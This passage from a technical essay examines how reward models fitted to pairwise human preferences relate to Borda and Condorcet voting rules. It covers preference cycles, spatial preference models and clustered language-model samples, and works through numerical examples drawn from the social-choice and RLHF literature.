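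Small panels may not identify each majority reliably enough to produce majority labels. Suppose a developer shows every comparison to a fresh panel of five annotators and records the panel's majority. N beats a given rival in about 51.9% of panels, so the label frequencies are still close to the original probabilities and the fitted reward still puts G first. N needs to win more than 90% of panels to overtake G, which would require panels of about 4,100 people.

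Xiao and colleagues also consider the opposite extreme, in which each pair gets only one annotator's judgment. They think this is close to common practice because a second opinion on every pair would double the cost. Every recorded preference is then 0 or 1, so ordinary Bradley–Terry fitting follows the Copeland rule on those records. They prove that the fitted model ranks a Condorcet winner first if the records contain one, and offer this as an explanation for the practical success of reinforcement learning from human feedback.

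But the winner in the records may differ from the winner in the population. If one randomly chosen annotator judges each pair among the ten responses, N wins all nine of its comparisons with probability 0.51⁹, or in about one of every 430 datasets. In every other dataset, G wins the most comparisons or ties for the most. The theorem holds in each dataset, but training almost never gives N alone the highest reward.

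## When preferences run in a cycle

Suppose annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability 0.8. Majority preference doesn't rank the responses, because each beats one rival and loses to the other. If μ draws the three equally often, the generalized Borda score doesn't rank them either, because each scores (0.5 + 0.8 + 0.2)/3 = 0.5. The score does give an order if μ draws them with unequal probabilities.

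| Weights on A, B, C | b(A) | b(B) | b(C) | Order by score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | None |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.56 | C, A, B |
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.41 | A, B, C |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.50 | A, C, B |

In the second row, C comes first because it beats A, the most common opponent. This order comes entirely from μ, since the preferences would stay the same if we renamed A as B, B as C and C as A.

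For A and B, the definition of b gives

b(A) − b(B) = 0.3 − 0.9 μ(C),

so A outscores B exactly when C has less than a third of the weight. The same rule holds for the other two pairs around the cycle, and a developer can produce any of the six possible orders by choosing μ. Fitting a Bradley–Terry reward to independent draws from μ doesn't help, because the fitted rewards follow the same order.

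Updating the opponents after each round of training makes the policies cycle. Without a penalty, training against the second row's μ gives a policy that always returns C. If the developer makes this policy the new μ, the next version always returns B, the next A, and the next C again. Each version beats its predecessor 80% of the time, but the fourth is identical to the first. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) describes the same problem in game-playing programs that learn by playing against themselves. This kind of training relies on the assumption that a program that beats the latest version also beats all the earlier ones.

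### Where cycles come from

A group can have cyclic preferences even if every member's preferences are consistent. Saari (1985), in *The Optimal Ranking Method is the Borda Count*, gives one of the oldest examples, the *Condorcet triplet*. One voter ranks A above B above C, another B above C above A, and a third C above A above B. A then beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 2 votes to 1. Saari also proves that any pattern of pairwise majority results, with or without ties, can come from some set of complete rankings.

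However, consistent annotators cannot produce a cycle as strong as 0.8. A complete ranking agrees with at most two of the three preferences in the cycle, so the three probabilities can add up to at most 2, but here they add up to 2.4. If no annotator calls a tie and each always gives the same answer to the same pair, at least 40% of them must hold the cyclic preference.

In *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008) note that one person can have cyclic preferences when judging on several criteria. An annotator might pick the friendlier of two answers unless the other is much more accurate. If A is the friendliest and least accurate answer, C is the most accurate and least friendly, and B is in between on both, this annotator could prefer A to B and B to C for friendliness, but C to A for accuracy.

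### The best additive summary

The *margin* of y over z is P(y ≻ z) − 1/2. Any score s gives an additive prediction of this margin, s(y) − s(z). No score can match all the margins in the cycle, because the predicted margins around A, B and C must add up to zero, while the actual ones add up to 0.9. But we can still look for the score whose predictions come closest.

If we measure the error by the average of

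[P(y ≻ y′) − 1/2 − (s(y) − s(y′))]²

over independent draws of y and y′ from μ, the best score is b, up to an added constant. To prove this, let c(y, y′) be the error that b leaves:

c(y, y′) = P(y ≻ y′) − 1/2 − (b(y) − b(y′)).

For any fixed y, c(y, y′) averages to zero over y′. The terms cancel because P(y ≻ y′) averages to b(y) and b(y′) averages to one half.

Now take any other score s and let h = b − s. Its error on a pair is c(y, y′) + h(y) − h(y′), and the square of this is

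c(y, y′)² + 2c(y, y′)(h(y) − h(y′)) + (h(y) − h(y′))².

The middle term averages to zero. If we hold y fixed, h(y) is a constant and c(y, y′) averages to zero over y′. The part with h(y′) also averages to zero when we hold y′ fixed, since c(y, y′) = −c(y′, y). The first term doesn't depend on s. The last term is never negative, and its average is zero only if h is constant across the responses drawn from μ. The best s is therefore b plus a constant.

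The function c is the *cyclic part* of the preferences. Setting s = 0 in the same calculation splits the average squared margin into a piece from differences in b and a piece from c. In the three-response cycle, differences in b account for only about 13% of the average squared margin when the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and for none of it when the weights are equal.

### When the cyclic part reverses an order

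Rearranging the definition of c gives

P(y ≻ z) − 1/2 = [b(y) − b(z)] + c(y, z).

The score reverses a majority preference when y has the higher score but a majority prefers z. In every such case, the first term on the right is positive and the sum is negative, so the cyclic part must be negative and larger in size than the difference in scores.

For the five annotators who ranked A, B and C, with a uniform μ, the margins split as follows.

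| Comparison | Margin | Difference in b | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.100 | −0.067 | 0.167 |
| B over C | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.167 |
| C over A | −0.100 | −0.267 | 0.167 |

The cyclic part has the same strength from A to B, from B to C, and from C to A. It is large enough to reverse the order of A and B, but not of the other two pairs. Differences in score account for 69% of the average squared margin and the cyclic part for 31%.

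The other reversals follow the same pattern. In the set of ten responses that included a narrow majority winner N and a general favorite G, N scored 0.39 less than G under a uniform μ. But the cyclic part added 0.40 in N's favor, leaving N ahead by 0.01.

We can also calculate the cyclic part from triangles of responses. For three responses y, z and w, Jiang and colleagues call the sum of the margins of y over z, z over w and w over y a *curl*. It is zero if the margins are exactly additive. If we draw w from μ, the average curl is c(y, z), because the margin of z over w averages to b(z) − 1/2 and the margin of w over y averages to 1/2 − b(y).

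With only three responses, c(A, B) is the curl multiplied by μ(C), since a triangle that repeats A or B has a curl of zero. The curl for the five annotators is 0.1 + 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.5, so

b(A) − b(B) = 0.1 − 0.5 μ(C).

This explains why B ranked ahead of A only when C had more than 20% of the weight. Changing μ redistributes the cyclic part among the three pairs, but the curl depends only on the annotators.

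### A cyclic part without a cycle

Preferences can have a cyclic part without a majority cycle, as they do for the five annotators, who have a clear majority order of A, B, C. This can happen even when all annotators agree. If everyone ranked A above B above C, each margin in that direction would be 0.5. The curl would then be 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5 and the cyclic part under a uniform μ would be 0.167, both the same as before.

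Margins cannot exceed one half, so if A leads B and B leads C by the maximum, A's lead over C can't be the sum of the two, and the preferences have a cyclic part. Preferences that exactly follow a Bradley–Terry model have one for a similar reason. Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 give a curl of 0.231 + 0.231 − 0.381 = 0.081, although the score and the reward always agree on the order. A developer therefore has to compare the cyclic part with the differences in score to know whether it matters.

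When preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, replacing margins with log-odds removes the cyclic part, because the log-odds equal differences in reward. Balduzzi and colleagues allow either measure, and *Principal Trade-off Analysis* (2022) lists both among the possible measures of one competitor's advantage over another. But on the log-odds scale, the best additive summary is a response's average log-odds, which can rank responses differently than b does.

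Suppose one response wins 99.9% of comparisons against one opponent and 30% against another, while a second response wins 75% and 60%. If μ draws the two opponents equally often, the second response has the higher expected win rate, 0.675 against about 0.650. But the first has the higher average log-odds, 3.03 against 0.75, because log-odds grow rapidly as annotators approach unanimity. Log-odds are infinite at unanimity, so the five-annotator example has no such decomposition.

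In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) use a preference model for training language models. It calculates the log-odds that one response is preferred to another by adding a reward difference to a second term that can represent cycles, then applies the logistic function to get a probability. The second term combines two lists of numbers, one for each response, so that swapping the responses reverses the term's sign.

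An earlier model used only the second kind of term. Huang and colleagues prove that for any fixed list length, there are cycles for which that model cannot also represent another response that beats every member of the cycle. Adding a separate reward solves this, because the model can then give that response a high enough reward to beat them all.

Huang and colleagues report that their model improved on both a Bradley–Terry model and the earlier cyclic one in a test of reward models, for example by 1.23% when built on the language model Gemma-2B-it. The gain is modest, and a more flexible model could achieve it without cleanly separating rewards from cycles. That separation requires the second term to average to zero for every response. To get this, they assume that the lists of numbers point evenly in all directions, but training does not guarantee that they do.

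### From voting to games

In *The voters' paradox, spin, and the Borda count*, Zwicker (1991) borrowed the decomposition from electrical engineering. He treated candidates as points in a circuit and net voter preferences as currents between them. The cyclic component of the current measures the tendency towards a majority cycle.

Saari (2000) applied the idea to whole sets of ballots to try to explain every conflict between Borda and Condorcet rankings. The first part of this work, *Mathematical structure of voting paradoxes. I*, describes "Basic" sets of ballots, which essentially satisfy Arrow's independence condition, and attributes the conflicts and paradoxes to a separate *Condorcet* component.

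Jiang and colleagues were working with large, incomplete sets of ratings, such as a Netflix dataset missing 99% of the possible ratings. They fit scores to pairwise preferences by weighted least squares and show that, with complete data and equal weights, the solution is the Borda count. Weighting each pair by μ(y)μ(z) instead gives the generalized score, as proved above.

They propose using the size of the leftover part as a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking. A large leftover part doesn't necessarily make the whole ranking useless. In their example, people may disagree about the order of hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, and about the order of caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all prefer the second group to the first.

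Suppose each food in a group's cycle beats the next with probability 0.8, and every food in the better group beats every food in the other with probability 0.95. With a uniform μ over all six foods, those in the better group score 0.725 and the others score 0.275. The difference of 0.45 equals the margin between any two foods from different groups. Within each group, the scores are equal and the whole margin is cyclic.

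The certificate can miss a cycle if the data are incomplete. In the three-response cycle, for example, the leftover part is zero if nobody compares C with A, because additive scores can match the other two margins exactly.

Balduzzi and colleagues extended the decomposition to continuous spaces. They subtract one half from each win probability and average the result over opponents to get a rating, which equals b − 1/2. They then show that what remains after subtracting rating differences averages to zero. Their proof holds for any probability distribution on a compact space, so it covers an uneven μ. They also state that the two parts are orthogonal, but this is trivial because the product they define is zero for every pair of games. The intended result comes from multiplying the two parts at the same pair of responses and averaging over pairs. That average is zero, which is why the middle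 term vanishes in the least-squares proof.

Their *disc game* is a continuous version of the three-response cycle. Let each response be a point in a disc of radius 1, and set

P(v ≻ w) = 1/2 + (v₁w₂ − v₂w₁)/2.

Each point beats those less than half a turn counterclockwise from it and loses to those less than half a turn clockwise. The formula is linear in w, so b(v) depends on μ only through the average position of its draws. If μ is uniform, this average is the center of the disc and every response scores 0.5. If the average is (0.5, 0), the score becomes 0.5 − 0.25v₂, and the point (0, −1) ranks first with an expected win rate of 0.75. As with three responses, this order comes entirely from μ.

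### The same scores with a different majority winner

Adding or removing a cycle can change who wins a majority contest without changing any score. Suppose the five annotators had instead submitted these rankings:

- Two rank A above B above C.
- Two rank B above A above C.
- One ranks C above B above A.

A still gets 6 Borda points, B 7 and C 2. But B now beats A by 3 votes to 2 and C by 4 votes to 1, so B replaces A as the Condorcet winner. Someone who knew only the Borda scores could not tell whether A or B was the Condorcet winner.

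Goto and Nakada (2026) prove in *Recursive Borda Aggregation* that any candidate with an above-average Borda score can become the Condorcet winner while every candidate's score stays the same distance above or below the average. They measure each contest by its margin, votes for minus votes against. Their construction divides the candidate's surplus over the average into a small positive margin over each rival, then sets the margins among the rivals so that they also keep their distances from the average. Since a Condorcet winner always scores above average, Borda scores alone rule out only the candidates at or below the average as the Condorcet winner.

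The result concerns vote totals, and the new set of ballots may need more voters. Suppose six annotators all rank A above B above C above D. B scores above average, but it cannot become the Condorcet winner while the win rates stay fixed, because A's win rate of 0.875, counting self-comparisons, is possible only if everyone ranks A first.

With twelve annotators, it becomes possible. Suppose six rank the candidates B, A, C, D; three rank them A, D, C, B; two rank them C, A, D, B; and one ranks them B, A, D, C. Then B beats every rival by 7 votes to 5. The four candidates' points are 9 above, 3 above, 3 below and 9 below the average, as they were with six annotators. But A's win rate falls from 0.875 to 0.6875, and B's from 0.625 to 0.5625. For expected win rates, the construction therefore guarantees only the ratios between their differences from one half.

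A second example from Goto and Nakada shows why people disagree about whether the cyclic part should count. Among six voters, A and B tie for the highest Borda score, and A beats B by 4 votes to 2. Twelve more voters then arrive, four with each of the rankings B, A, C; C, B, A; and A, C, B. These twelve give every candidate the same number of points, so A and B remain tied. But eight of the twelve prefer B to A, so B now beats A by 10 votes to 8.

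Under the *consistency* principle in Peyton Young's 1974 characterization of the Borda count, a group that is indifferent overall should not change the result when it joins another group. The twelve voters are balanced among the three candidates, so this principle supports leaving them out. But two thirds of them prefer B to A, so they are not balanced if C is unavailable. Whether to count the cyclic part therefore depends on whether C is a real option or only an opponent used for scoring.

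Some voting rules recalculate Borda scores each time they remove candidates. The *Baldwin rule* removes the lowest-scoring candidate in each round, and the *Nanson rule* removes everyone at or below the average. Goto and Nakada prove that a rule in this family always chooses a Condorcet winner, if one exists, exactly when it never removes a candidate with an above-average score. For the original five annotators, both rules remove C and then choose A, which beats B by 3 votes to 2.

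Removing a response also removes it as an opponent, so these rules effectively change μ after each round. This is practical for a short list of models on a leaderboard, but it has no direct counterpart under a smooth μ on a continuous space, where removing responses one at a time doesn't change the scores of the others.

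## When responses lie in a space of features

Annotators often disagree about something measurable, such as how long a response should be. If we describe each response by numerical features, it becomes a point in a space. The space is a line if length is the only feature, and a plane if we add formality.

Suppose each annotator has an *ideal point*, the response they would like best, and prefers whichever of two responses is closer to it. The survey *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) calls such preferences *Euclidean*. The psychologist Coombs introduced this kind of model, and *PAL* (2024) proposes a version of it as an alternative to Bradley–Terry for learning what people want from language models. In PAL's version, annotators answer less reliably when two responses are almost equally far from their ideal point. The calculations below omit this noise.

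### From distances to scores

An annotator with ideal point v prefers to y exactly those responses that lie closer to v than y does. They fill a ball centered on v whose surface passes through y. On a line the ball is an interval, and in a plane it is a disc. If μ is smooth, ties have probability zero, so the general formula for b becomes

b(y) = 1 − E[μ(B(v, |y − v|))],

where B(v, ρ) is the ball of radius ρ around v and E is the average over annotators.

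Now let μ be uniform over a region of volume V that contains all these balls. In n dimensions, a ball of radius ρ has volume cₙρⁿ, where c₁ = 2 and c₂ = π. Therefore

b(y) = 1 − (cₙ/V) · E[|y − v|ⁿ],

and the response with the highest score is the one with the smallest average n-th power of distance from the annotators' ideals.

### One feature

In one example, response length is measured on a scale from −20 to 20, where 0 is a typical length. Two annotators have their ideal at 0 and a third has it at 6. A response's score is then one minus a twentieth of its average distance from the three ideals.

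| Response | Distances from the three ideals | Average distance | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 6 | 2.00 | 0.900 |
| 2 | 2, 2, 4 | 2.67 | 0.867 |
| −1 | 1, 1, 7 | 3.00 | 0.850 |
| 6 | 6, 6, 0 | 4.00 | 0.800 |

Response 0 has the highest score. It is also the Condorcet winner, because two of the three annotators like it best.

With an odd number of annotators on a line, the two winners are always the same if μ is uniform and the intervals fit. Moving a response slightly to the right brings it closer to everyone whose ideal lies to its right and further from everyone else. The average distance is therefore smallest at the median ideal, because moving the response in either direction from there takes it further from more than half the annotators. That same majority prefers the median to any response in that direction.

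The rest of the order can differ. The two annotators at 0 prefer −1 to 2, so the majority order places −1 above 2, but 2 has the higher score. For each annotator at 0, the interval of better responses is 2 units long for response −1 and 4 for response 2. For the annotator at 6, it is 14 units long for −1 and 8 for 2. Choosing 2 over −1 therefore lengthens the intervals of the first two annotators by 4 units in total and shortens the third annotator's by 6.

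Strong stochastic transitivity fails in this example. Two of the three annotators prefer response −1 to response 2, and all three prefer response 2 to response 11, but only two prefer response −1 to response 11.

Even the winners can differ if the region cuts off some of the intervals. Suppose 0 is the shortest possible answer and μ is uniform from 0 to 12. Three of five annotators want 0, and two want 6. Response 0 wins every comparison judged by the first three annotators and loses every comparison judged by the other two, so it scores 0.6. Response 6 wins half its comparisons with the first three and all of them with the other two, so it scores 0.7. Response 6 comes first although a majority wants 0. If the scale extended down to −6, response 0 would win again, by 0.733 to 0.600.

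### Two features

If we add formality as a second feature and the three annotators at 0, 0 and 6 all want a formality of 0, their ideals are (0, 0), (0, 0) and (6, 0). If μ is uniform over a square of side 40 centered on the origin, a response's score is now 1 − π/1600 times its average *squared* distance from these ideals.

| Response | Squared distances from the three ideals | Average | b |
|---|---|---|---|
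| (0, 0) | 0, 0, 36 | 12 | 0.976 |
| (2, 0) | 4, 4, 16 | 8 | 0.984 |

The response at (2, 0), the mean of the three ideals, now has the highest score, although two of the three annotators still prefer the origin. The annotators' preferences about length haven't changed and they all agree about formality, but the new feature changes how much each annotator's distance counts. For the annotator whose ideal is at 6, response 0 used to lose to every response in an interval 12 units long, and it now loses to every response in a disc of radius 6. The area of a disc grows with the square of its radius, so the score now gives more weight to annotators who are far from a response.

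In the plane, the score determines a simple order. If m is the mean of the ideals, the average squared distance from y to the ideals equals the average from m plus |y − m|². As long as all the discs fit inside the region,

b(y) = b(m) − π|y − m|²/V.

The score thus ranks responses by their distance from the mean, exactly as a single annotator with an ideal at (2, 0) would. In this example, the majority order matches that of the two annotators at the origin.

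Majorities depend more on the directions of voters' ideals from a response than on their distances. *A two-player voting game in Euclidean space* (2025) proves that no other point beats a point x by a majority exactly when every line through x has at most half the voters strictly on either side (in higher dimensions, hyperplanes replace lines). For example, suppose five voters have ideals at (0, 0), (0, 2), (0, −2), (1, 0) and (−5, 0). Any line through the origin has at most two ideals strictly on either side, so the origin is the Condorcet winner. Moving the last ideal to (−50, 0) would not change this, but it would move the mean from (−0.8, 0) to (−9.8, 0). With a large enough region, the Borda winner would move with the mean.

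Often no point satisfies this condition, though the mean still has the highest score. For example, if three annotators have ideals at the corners of a triangle, every point loses to some other point by two votes to one, and majorities can form a cycle.

Caplin and Nalebuff (1991) give conditions under which no alternative can win a 64% majority against the mean voter's favorite. Populations of three annotators can fall outside these conditions, since the origin beats (2, 0) with 67% of the vote.

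Each additional feature gives distant annotators more weight. If the same three annotators agree on everything except length, the highest-scoring length with n ≥ 2 features is 6/(1 + 2^(1/(n−1))). This is 2 for two features, 2.49 for three and 2.88 for ten, and it approaches 3, the midpoint between the two ideals, as n grows. The limit is the midpoint no matter how many annotators hold each ideal. With 99 annotators whose ideal length is 0 and one whose ideal is 6, the best length is 0.06 with two features but 2.25 with ten.

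A developer could not see this effect in data, because nearly all opponents drawn uniformly would be far worse than the responses being tested. With ten features and a region 40 units wide in each, the response at the origin would lose about one comparison in 200 million.

### Spatial voting

*The Borda count in n-dimensional issue space* (Feld and Grofman, 1988) extends the Borda count to political positions in a space. In an unbounded space, a voter may rank an infinite area of positions below a given one, so the paper measures the area ranked above it instead. A position's *inverse Borda count* is the area of positions that each voter prefers to it, summed over all voters. The Borda winner is the position with the smallest total.

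They assume Euclidean preferences and a finite, odd number of voters, ignore complications from ties, and treat every point in the space as available. On a line, they prove that the Borda winner and the Condorcet winner are both at the median voter's ideal point. In two dimensions, they place the Borda winner at the mean of the voters' ideal points, and in n dimensions, at the point that minimizes the sum of the n-th powers of the distances to those ideal points. They think a Condorcet winner is unlikely to exist in two or more dimensions, and conclude that if one did, it would differ from the Borda winner except in very implausible circumstances.

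Even when responses lie on a line, the Condorcet and Borda winners can differ if only a few positions are available. Feld and Grofman give an example with five voters whose rankings match those of the five annotators who ranked A, B and C. These rankings fit on a line with A at 0, B at 4 and C at 6, where three voters have their ideal point at 0 and two have theirs at 4.5. The Condorcet winner is still A and the Borda winner is still B, because the opponents occupy only three points instead of filling the line.

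Feld and Grofman also describe how missing alternatives can change the winner. In their example, four voters have ideals at 0, two at 10 and one at 15, and only positions from 0 to 15 are available. They report that the Borda winner moves from 0 to 10, but by their definition the two positions tie, each with an inverse count of 45. Their general point still holds, as the example of the five annotators with ideals at 0 and 6 shows. They recommend the Borda count only where the set of alternatives is unambiguously defined.

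They had hoped the Borda winner would lie near the center of the *yolk*, the smallest sphere that touches every hyperplane dividing the voters in half, but it can lie arbitrarily far away. Adding two voters on opposite sides of the center barely affects the yolk, but it can move the mean a long way if one of them is much further out. They cite earlier work by Grofman and others arguing that the Copeland winner is almost always close to the center.

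Dougherty and Ragan (2024), in *Borda count in a forward agenda*, study committees that keep receiving new proposals. The *core* of a voting rule is the set of alternatives that no proposal can displace. They prove that the core for the Borda count is empty in many cases where the core for majority rule is not.

The Borda count and majority rule always agree when there are two options, so they can differ only when there are more. For the three annotators in the plane, (0, 0) beats (2, 0) by two votes to one in a direct contest. If we add (2, 0.1) and (2, 0.2), near-copies of (2, 0) with slightly too much formality, all three annotators rank both copies just below (2, 0), which then beats (0, 0) by 7 Borda points to 6. Dummett (1998), in *The Borda count and agenda manipulation*, calls this the classic objection to the Borda count. He doubts that anyone would often exploit it deliberately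 but accepts that it points to a defect.

The Borda count can perform well even when the core is empty. Dougherty and Ragan simulated voters who made random proposals in a two-dimensional policy space and voted sincerely. The Borda count moved policies to the general area of the Copeland winner. Within twenty rounds, it typically did better than majority rule at reaching policies that nobody could improve on without harming someone else, and at approaching the policy with the greatest total benefit. Over 1,000 rounds, majority rule often did better.

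### Opponents that cluster

The distance formula requires opponents spread evenly through the space, but a language model's samples tend to be similar. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) drew 50 responses per prompt from each of 25 models on 100 open-ended prompts. They measured similarity by comparing numerical representations of the responses' meaning. For 79% of model-prompt combinations, the average similarity exceeded 0.8, while randomly paired responses from the whole collection fell between 0.1 and 0.2. When they asked for a metaphor about time, the responses from all 25 models formed two visible clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

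If nearly all of μ's mass is in one small cluster, b(y) is close to the share of annotators who prefer y to a typical member of that cluster. The table uses the earlier example of responses on a line, with two annotators at 0 and one at 6, and compares uniformly distributed opponents with opponents that all lie within 0.5 of a single point.

| Opponents | b(0) | b(2) | b(6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from −20 to 20 | 0.900 | 0.867 | 0.800 |
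| Clustered at −3 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.333 |
| Clustered at 1 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Clustered at 7 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 1.000 |

If the model's answers are all too long, at about 7, response 6 gets a perfect score because every annotator prefers it to them. Two of the three annotators would still much prefer response 0. But the annotator at 6 votes against response 0 in every comparison, because even the model's usual answers are closer to the length they want. The winner is now neither the median ideal nor the mean.

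Responses 0 and 2 both win every comparison against opponents clustered at −3, so they tie. Responses with different rewards could tie in the same way when annotators made no errors.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) found this kind of mismatch between opponents and ideals. The study surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and placed their preferred responses on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from security to self-expression. People's average positions centered on the middle but spread into all four quadrants. The English responses of 21 language models fell almost entirely in the secular, self-expressive quadrant and matched only 41% of the human positions. Sampling more randomly did not consistently widen the range of values.

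One remedy is to reweight the samples to approximate a uniform μ. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) weight each sampled response by the share of the space closer to it than to any other sample, and each comparison by the product of its two responses' weights. As with independent draws, the fitted reward then follows the generalized Borda score, with these weights as μ.

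In the paper's example, the samples are three corners of a unit square, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), with weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of (1, 1) at (0.9, 1) gives the original a weight of 0.025 and the copy 0.395. Their combined weight of 0.42 is only slightly more than the original's earlier 0.375. With equal weights, adding the copy would raise the combined weight from a third to a half.

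Procaccia and colleagues also tested the method on descriptions of Paris. A language model wrote the descriptions and simulated annotators who cared differently about food, art and romance. Adding near-copies changed the topic with the highest ordinary fitted reward from romance to art, but barely changed the weighted rewards. The test used a single prompt and simulated annotators, and Procaccia and colleagues do not claim to know how common the problem is in practice.

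Their weights require choosing features and a region to fill. They used a cube in a high-dimensional space of text features, and much of such a cube may not correspond to any text a person could write. Reweighting also cannot supply responses the model never produced. If no sample expresses traditional values, the nearest secular sample receives all the weight for that part of the space.

Zhang and colleagues address the missing responses by asking a model for four responses at once that represent diverse values. On their everyday prompts, the share of sets with at least one traditional response rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one that emphasized security rose from 30% to 53%. Models trained on such sets learned to follow these values much better than models trained on independent samples from 21 models.

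However, responses written to differ from one another are not independent draws. If annotators compare responses from the same set, the fitted reward may therefore not follow b for any single μ. Pairing responses from separately generated sets would restore independence and keep the wider range, but annotators would see fewer direct contrasts between opposing values.
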